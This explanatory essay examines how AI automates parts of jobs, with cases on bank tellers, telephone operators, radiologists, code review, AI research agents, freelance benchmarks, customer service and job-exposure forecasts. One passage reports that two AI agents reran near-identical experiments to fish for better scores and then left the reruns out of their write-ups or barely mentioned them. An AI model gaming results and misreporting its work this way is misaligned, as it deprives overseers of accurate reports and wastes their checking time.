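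The researchers regard sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit and sharing within industries as more realistic in the near term. But AI companies already sell the same general-purpose models to firms in every industry, so the first row of the table probably describes fewer and fewer cases. The survey dates from late 2023, and a firm that can buy a capable model today may not need to train one for each kind of work.

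Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with automatic switching. Connecting calls was hard to automate separately because it was tied to many other activities, and automatic switching paid only in larger markets. It spread as the equipment improved and the areas it served grew.

The estimates for partial automation are probably too favourable because they assume that a person can take over exactly where AI stopped, without spending time understanding or checking what it did. An inspector who has to choose between two remaining faults may need to study the whole photograph again, which could use up much of the two-thirds saved. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, assume that checking is the only human work left in a chain. If checking is slow, a firm has more reason either to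 make AI accurate enough to work alone or to leave the whole step to a person.

"Full automation" in the table covers only the visual part of each kind of work. Visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of American pay, even if the whole economy shares each system. Airport security screeners are the most affected occupation in the paper. When firms share systems within an industry, AI could take over about 24% of a screener's working time, nearly all of it through full automation. For zoologists, who may have to distinguish about 260 kinds of animals, the figure is about 6%, all of it through partial automation.

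The paper gives the example of a van driver's vehicle inspection, which it divides into about 20 visual checks, such as whether there is enough oil. A camera system might do all of them, but somebody would still have to listen to the engine and feel whether the tyres are firm.

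## What became of occupations after one of their steps was automated?

Banks still employed tellers after cash machines arrived, and phone companies still employed operators for a time after automatic switching. Both occupations shrank later, tellers by about a third and operators almost to nothing. The timing depended mostly on how much more of the service customers bought once it took less labour, and on whether they still needed a person for any part of it.

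### How fast demand has to grow

Employment holds steady if output grows enough to offset the fall in labour per unit, as when the firm in the earlier example halved its hours per consignment and shipped twice as many.

Customers may buy more because the price has fallen. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly they respond. If it is the same at every price, employment holds when

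$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(h_0/h_1)}{\ln(P_0/P_1)}$$

where *h* is labour per unit, *P* is the price, and 0 and 1 mean before and after automation. If labour per unit halves and the price falls by 30%, the elasticity must be ln 2 / ln(1/0.7), or about 1.9. (Dividing 100% by 30% would give 3.3, but that shortcut works only for small changes.)

The price usually falls by less than the labour does, because labour is only part of the cost. The table assumes that the machine costs nothing and that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers.

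| Labour's share of the price | Elasticity needed if labour per unit halves | Elasticity needed if it falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 11.6 |

Many goods and services have a price elasticity of demand below 1, so a lower price alone won't keep everyone employed. Demand also has to grow for another reason, such as higher incomes or a better product.

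Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. That would fill everyone's day only if customers bought ten times as much or people spent longer on each unit to do it better. Otherwise, as Gans says of lawyers, there may be less work and fewer people doing it.

### Bank tellers, before and after the banking app

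The United States had about 60,000 cash machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002. Over the same years, the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which uses data collected by the economist James Bessen. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers and cost less to run, so banks opened more branches. Bessen found that between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. He also writes that handling cash became a less important part of the job, and that tellers who knew their customers could sell them profitable financial products.

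With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the cities needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. They had only 43% more, so they would have lost about 7% of their tellers. Nationally, the number of tellers grew by 5% between 1985 and 2002, but total American employment grew by more than a quarter, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce.

Econlife goes further and says that the cash machine "increased the number of bank tellers". The figures can't show that the machine caused the increase, because governments were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches. Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine* gives a longer series, which rises from just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. Combined with Bessen's data, this series suggests that about two-thirds of the increase came before 1985, when cash machines were still fairly rare.

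Online and mobile banking had a different effect. Customers could now pay bills, move money and deposit cheques without visiting a branch, and the Richmond Fed reports that branch closures then rose sharply, especially at large banks. *The Co-Evolution Imperative* reports that the number of American branches fell 15%, from 86,469 in 2017 to 73,649 in 2025, with closures slowing towards the end of that period. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000 teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010. That implies about 490,000 tellers in 2010, far fewer than the Ford School's 600,000, so the sources must define the job differently. From 600,000, the fall would be more than 40%.

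The cash machine had automated one step of a visit to the bank, but the banking app made most visits unnecessary, along with the steps that tellers still did. Although lower branch costs had protected tellers' jobs, they helped little once fewer customers came in.

### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first 30 years of delay partly to poor equipment and partly to all the activities that depended on the operator.

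Besides plugging in a wire to connect each call, a telephone operator timed the call, wrote the billing ticket, helped callers who had the wrong number and dealt with emergencies. An automatic exchange needed another way to do each of these things. Callers asked for a number by the name of the exchange and four digits, and nobody could dial a name until AT&T put letters on the dial. The company also had to supply new handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices. Preparing one exchange took two to three years, although the changeover took minutes.

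Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how neighbouring activities can block automation. Each activity consists of one step of its own and one shared step, which here is connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

$$g = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha m - \beta c$$

where *m* is the number of automated steps (0, 1 or 2), and *c* is 1 if both steps use the same technology and 0 if they don't. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The activity costs 0.80 if people do both steps, 0.85 if a machine does only the shared step, and 0.50 if machines do both. The company would lose money by automating only the connecting of calls, even if the machines were free. It has to automate everything or nothing, and automating everything may cost too much until the equipment improves.

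The other 60 years had more to do with the size of each local market. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in large cities, and AT&T automated those first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

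*Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) puts more weight on the sharp rise in operators' wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not automate sooner. Both explanations could be right, since the national rise in wages may explain when AT&T started to automate, while city size explains where. AT&T's monopoly is a less likely cause of the delay, since Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

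### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators kept growing for about three decades after AT&T began to automate. The figures up to 1940 come from census data in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), those for 1950 to 1984 from Price, and the last from BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Price's figure for 1920, 178,000 operators, doesn't exactly match the census figure.

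| Year | Telephone operators in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 75,000 |
| 1920 | 140,000 |
| 1930 | 205,000 |
| 1940 | 194,000 |
| About 1950 | 342,000 |
| 1960 | Under 250,000 |
| 1984 | 40,000 |
| 2023 | 4,600 |

Demand for calls explains much of the early growth in employment. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of calls rose 6.6-fold while telephone companies' staff per million calls fell by 36%, so the companies employed more than four times as many people. Between 1927 and 1937, a period that includes the Great Depression, calls rose by only 6% and staff per call fell by 17%, so employment fell by 11%.

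When a city of up to 100,000 people changed to dial telephones, it immediately lost about 36% of its women operators. (Feigenbaum and Gross write "nearly 50%", apparently because they read a logarithmic estimate of −0.443 as a percentage.) The others stayed because long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies still needed a person.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 telephone operators over ten years, from one census to the next, because most women changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city automated were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third from the share who would otherwise have stayed. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and the former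 operators who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

Younger women who had not yet started work did better. Their employment rate didn't fall in the cities that automated, because more of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant staff. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had reduced demand, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire.

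### Radiologists and image-reading software

Radiology is a more recent case, and its outcome is still open. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five or perhaps ten years software would read scans better than they did. Hospitals now use many such programs, but in 2025 American hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology posts and offered a record number of training places.

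One reason software has not replaced radiologists is that many programs look for a single problem in a single kind of image, such as bleeding in a brain scan. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss the results with them, perform procedures such as biopsies, and take legal responsibility for the report.

Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and software halves that. Labour per scan then falls by 20%, so hospitals need as many radiologists as before if they do 25% more scans. If the software did all the reading and nobody had to check it, hospitals would have to do 67% more scans to need the same number of radiologists. An ageing population makes a 25% increase quite easy to reach over several years, but a 67% increase would be much harder, especially if the software arrived quickly.

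The shortage shows that the software's good performance at reading images was a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would want. It doesn't show that the software created jobs. Doctors were already ordering more scans, and radiologists take many years to train, so hospitals can't quickly hire more when demand rises.

### Pay can rise while jobs disappear

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on an occupation's pay and employment depends on whether it removes the expert steps, which take specialised knowledge and training, or the simpler ones. If it removes the simpler steps, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert steps, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that pay tends to fall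 in this second case even though the automation makes the work more productive.

Computers took over bookkeepers' routine entries and left them with the exceptions and problems. Computers also took over work from inventory clerks, but it was the most expert part of their job. MIT Sloan reports that the number of inventory clerks more than doubled while their real wages fell by 13%.

Autor and Thompson identified the steps that American occupations lost or gained between 1977 and 2018 and measured how much expertise those steps required. According to a summary of their results, where automation removed simple steps, wages rose by 18% for each standard deviation by which the occupation became more expert, while employment fell. The type of step mattered separately from the number of steps, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes. Employment tended to rise in occupations that gained steps and to fall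 in those that became more expert.

These results help explain why automating routine work has often raised pay in the occupations that did most of it, even as those occupations lost jobs. But the results are patterns across occupations, and other changes over those 40 years, such as rising education or work moving abroad, may have affected both expertise and pay. It is also unclear why removing the easy part of a job would disqualify anyone, since a bookkeeper who could do the whole job could already do its hardest part. Presumably many bookkeepers did mostly routine entries, and employers no longer needed them when those entries disappeared.

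### When the senior job survives and the junior one doesn't

Firms can also change which steps belong to which job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) starts from the same trade-off as the example of the professor who wipes the board. Simple steps waste an expert's time, but handing them to someone else also takes time. A machine that anyone can use through a standard interface makes it easier to split a job. If using the machine requires knowledge of the case, the person who has that knowledge may take on more steps.

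This can eliminate a junior job. At a hypothetical law firm, a lawyer costs $200 an hour and a junior costs $50. The junior needs 20 hours to review the documents in a case, and the lawyer needs two hours to brief the junior and go over the findings.

| Who is responsible for the review | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, briefed by the lawyer | $1,400 | $500 |
| Lawyer alone | $4,000 | $400 |

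With AI, the review takes two hours of giving instructions and checking, whoever does it. Delegating the work used to save the lawyer a great deal of money, but now briefing the junior costs more than it saves. If the briefing took less than an hour and a half, the junior would keep the work. Either way, the review takes far less human time than before. A study that followed only the lawyers would show that AI had made them more productive, but it might miss the juniors who had left.

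Gans's paper is theoretical, but something similar happened in telephone exchanges. When a city automated, the number of women operators under 26 fell by about 41%, while the number of older ones fell by only 28% because the remaining calls were more complicated. Telephone companies also employed more managers and inspectors, as well as more clerks and mechanics, who took over operators' former work or looked after the new equipment. In some generations, as many as 10% to 15% of young women may have lost the chance of a first job as an operator.

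The new boundaries between occupations aren't always predictable. Gans suggests that if AI reads the scans, a hospital could have one doctor advise colleagues and monitor the software, or give the monitoring to a separate specialist. The radiologist's pay might then depend on skills that mattered little before. Official statistics could record the first arrangement as one radiologist and the second as a radiologist and a technician, even if both left the same amount of human work.

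### What separated survival from disappearance?

| Occupation and period | What technology took over | Demand for the work that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers, 1985–2002 | Handing out much of the cash | Rose, because banks opened more branches | 5% more jobs |
| Tellers since 2010 | Most reasons to visit a branch | Fell | At least a quarter fewer jobs |
| Operators, 1920 to about 1950 | Connecting many local calls | Rose with the number of calls | About twice as many jobs |
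| Operators since about 1950 | Nearly all other calls | Almost disappeared | About 99% fewer jobs |
| Radiologists up to 2025 | Parts of image reading | Rose with the number of scans | Shortage of radiologists |

An occupation gained work from having more customers only while each customer still needed some of its work. When callers could dial only local numbers themselves, more telephone traffic also meant more long-distance calls for operators to connect. Once callers could dial those too, traffic could grow while creating hardly any work for operators. The work left for the 4,600 operators of 2023 would have to grow about 74-fold to employ as many operators as in 1950.

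Tellers, by contrast, lost jobs because people stopped coming into the branch to withdraw money. Persuading a customer to take out a mortgage is still hard to automate, but that didn't protect tellers. A remaining step can therefore be hard to automate and still disappear, because customers find another way to get what they want. Radiologists seem safer from this, since a patient with a suspected tumour can't easily do without a scan. They are more at risk of losing work the way operators did, if software can read most scans and hospitals and regulators stop requiring a doctor to check them.

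At the time, it was hard to tell how long telephone operators' remaining work would last. Price reports that in 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the occupation's decline might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls operators still dealt with, from credit-card calls to conference calls. The telephone companies installed their first permanent electronic exchange the following year, and two decades later only 40,000 operators were left.

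## How much of a whole workflow can AI agents complete?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A person sets the goal, and the agent takes an action, checks the result and takes another until it determines that it has finished. For example, an agent can fix a fault in a program by opening the files, changing them, running the tests and submitting the fix, whereas a chatbot might only suggest how to fix it.

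Agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts that length at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, so it doubled more than ten times in about four years. Agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

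Finishing a task doesn't complete the workflow if someone else has to accept the result. For example, colleagues have to approve a code change, referees have to accept a paper, and clients have to sign off on a design. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tests of economically valuable work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. Before such a test starts, a person has usually worked out what the client wants and gathered the files.

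### Code that waits for a reviewer

Programmers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before anyone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, it compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

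Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the company spent $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request.

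Work backed up at the review step. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The table combines the growth in volume with the share of pull requests that people reviewed.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
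| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, though the share they reviewed fell. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. AI review programs covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

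Within a year, the company had stopped using people for part of a step that automation had left to them. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there is no sign yet that this did harm. But that measure misses faults that appear months later and code that will be hard for others to change. The company set no limits on its developers' use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

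Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,100 public code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very active people. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, and it later fell below 30%.

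### From code to software that people use

After review, somebody still has to release the software, and somebody has to want it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

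| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the people who still have to review the changes and launch the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Suppose AI-produced code and human work have equal weight in the weak-link formula, and code, human work and output all start at 1. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise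 output only to 1.26.

Customers may be a further bottleneck. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but has changed little on SourceForge, a download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. Either the additional applications aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

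Counting releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain more improvements than before. The study also leaves out most software that firms write for their own use, which needs no launch and has users waiting for it.

### Research that the experts rejected

An agent can do nearly every step of a research project and still produce a paper that no expert would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in a model's data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented processors for its experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference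 reviewers would.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on the conference's six-point scale, both clear rejections. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

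The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' tools included an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting either paper in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again, and both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

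Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the experiment also showed that most collaborators had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would match the gain from a recently published one it had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

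Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Researchers therefore had to check each result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data still couldn't match it, so agents seem to have trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

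AI companies describe much greater progress inside their own laboratories. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a rather vague prompt. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes a model's skills and behaviour.) According to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. These claims don't necessarily conflict with the failed papers. Post-training a smaller model probably follows known methods and has clear measures of success, while the two conference questions had neither. The small share of decisions that people make at Anthropic could also include the most important ones, such as whether to abandon a project.

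### Projects that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance jobs, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare each AI delivery with a professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

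The results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with the newest from July 2026.

| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out and rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Some of the increase may come from better resources. The three newest models had professional design software, up to 24 hours per project and a separate agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

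At Fable 5's rate, about 38 of the 240 deliveries were acceptable. If every attempt had cost the full $150 limit, the AI would have cost about $950 per acceptable project, more than the $580 that a professional charged on average. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, but the calculation leaves out the cost of having a person check the deliveries to find the roughly one in six that is acceptable.

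The person who judges the agents' work is hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, more than twice what human judges found. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still weak at using such software.

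METR's 12-hour figure for software also can't be applied to freelance work in general. On these projects, agents did no worse on jobs that took professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

Models released since July still fall short of human employees in some settings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that slightly older model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work. Even if it does outperform every other model, it may still fall short of an employee.

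### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is different because a computer can check proofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

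With a checker like this, an AI system can make thousands of mistakes on the way to a proof without a person having to find any of them. Because the final check takes almost no effort, even a very long AI chain with a low chance of success can be worthwhile. Most other work has no such checker. Software tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet, and no program can certify that a research question was worth asking or that a client will like a ring.

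People still did part of the work on the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Others ran independent checks. Someone also has to check that the file really states the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes whatever the file states. Mathematicians who want to use the ideas have to understand them. A 76,000-line version that appeared five days later would take about five weeks to read at the same pace.

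The prompt alone can be a poor guide to how much people contributed. For an earlier Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, notes that such general prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. Training is like writing the software for a driverless truck, since one model serves any number of problems. Choosing the problem and verifying the solution must be repeated for each result, so they are leftover steps.

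### Customer service, where some firms reversed course

In customer service, the customer decides whether an answer was good enough, and often doesn't tell the company. A customer who gives up on a chatbot can look the same in the records as one whose problem it solved. Firms can therefore cut staff before they know how much of the work the AI has taken over.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. If an agent works 160 hours a month, that is only about three minutes per conversation, so many of the chats must have been simple, or agents had been handling several at once.

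In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company had found that some customers needed a person, and it began recruiting again so that customers could always reach one. But it kept its AI assistant, which continued to take on more of the total work. That November, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

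In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let all the affected staff keep them. The bank's own figure was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine people.

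The cut at Salesforce, an American software company, was much larger. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations and that its support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000, a 44% drop. The company said it had moved hundreds of the support staff to other jobs. Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff had a reason to present them as a success. If his figures are right, the roughly 5,000 remaining staff handle the other half of the conversations, which take only slightly longer on average than the ones AI took over.

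## How should forecasts of AI replacing occupations treat leftover steps?

Forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace usually start from exposure, the share of an occupation's steps that a technology could perform or speed up. An exposure score doesn't show how long the leftover steps will take or how many people they will keep busy. For 100 workers with 70% exposure, anywhere from 6 to 75 jobs could remain under plausible assumptions.

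### From an exposure score to a number of jobs

An occupation's exposure is an average over its steps. If step *i* takes up a share *w*ᵢ of working time and has a score *b*ᵢ between 0 (AI is no help) and 1 (AI can do it or greatly speed it up), the exposure is

$$E = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

The simplest forecast multiplies an occupation's exposure by its employment, so an occupation with 100,000 workers and an exposure of 0.7 would lose 70,000 jobs. This assumes that AI removes all the human time from every exposed step, that nobody checks its work, and that customers buy no more than before.

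Other forecasters choose a cut-off and count every job that scores above it as "at risk". Small differences in scores can then produce large differences in the count, which helps explain why two well-known estimates differ so much.

### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do all the work in each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine O*NET measures such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations whose estimated probability of computerisation was above 70%. Heavy-truck drivers scored 79%, so the 47% includes all of them, even local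 drivers who spend much of the day handling freight.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American figure at 9% in a paper for the OECD. They used a survey of what individual workers reported doing, and estimated how those activities related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. People with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but about three-quarters of those clerks did group work or had face-to-face contact in their jobs.

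Arntz and colleagues kept the 70% cut-off, which enlarged the gap. Suppose 25 of 100 clerks do work that is 90% automatable, and the other 75 do work that is 66% automatable. The average is 72%, so a forecast that scores the occupation as a whole counts all 100 clerks as at risk, while one that scores each clerk counts 25. With a cut-off of 65%, both forecasts would count all 100.

Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might be able to do within a decade or two, not how many jobs firms would automate. Arntz and colleagues took better account of leftover steps, but a job that is 66% automatable may still be lost even though it falls below their cut-off. If a machine takes over two-thirds of the work of three clerks, one clerk may be able to do the rest.

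### What the newer exposure scores measure

Most recent studies use scores that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023. A step scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. According to aleximas, Eloundou's team found that around 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their steps affected, and roughly 19% could see at least half affected.

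Eloundou and colleagues don't claim that these workers will lose their jobs, or that employers will adopt AI by a particular date. Their scores also don't distinguish between doing a step and helping with it. If steps with a score of 1 fill 70% of the working day and each becomes exactly twice as fast, workers save 35% of their time, half of what they would save if those steps no longer took them any time. They could save more, since twice as fast is the minimum for a score of 1.

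People also use AI for far less than the scores suggest is possible. In March 2026, Anthropic combined the scores with records of how people used Claude at work. It gave full weight to automated uses and half weight to uses that augmented a person's work. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude's use covered only 33%. About 30% of workers, such as cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure. The data omit other companies' models, so they understate total use. But some of the gap between possible and observed use is probably real. For example, authorising drug refills has a score of 1, yet Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do it.

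The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections* describes a more cautious use of exposure scores. The agency used them to identify the occupations most likely to be affected, then researched employment trends further before making its projections. Those projections differ widely between occupations with similar exposure. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the agency's highest exposure group, but by 2035 it expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, according to TechInformed.

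These projections may be wrong too. Anthropic notes that the agency's past forecasts for occupations were little better than extending existing trends. It also cites an earlier measure of which jobs could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

### Why adding up exposed steps can overstate job losses

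Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when the steps of a job depend on one another, because automating some steps makes the others more valuable. In July 2026, Gans proposed six questions to ask before turning a score into a forecast. The table applies them to lawyers.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which steps are exposed? | Automating timesheets leaves the main service as it was, but automating legal research may not |
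| What expertise remains? | If the leftover steps need rarer skills, fewer people qualify, and their pay may rise |
| Does the time saved improve the other steps? | A firm may prefer better-prepared cases to a smaller staff |
| Will firms redraw the job? | Leftover steps may move to another occupation, which then grows |
| How strongly does demand respond to price and quality? | Cheaper or better advice may attract new clients |
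| What do the data miss? | People may work longer or harder without any change in the payroll |

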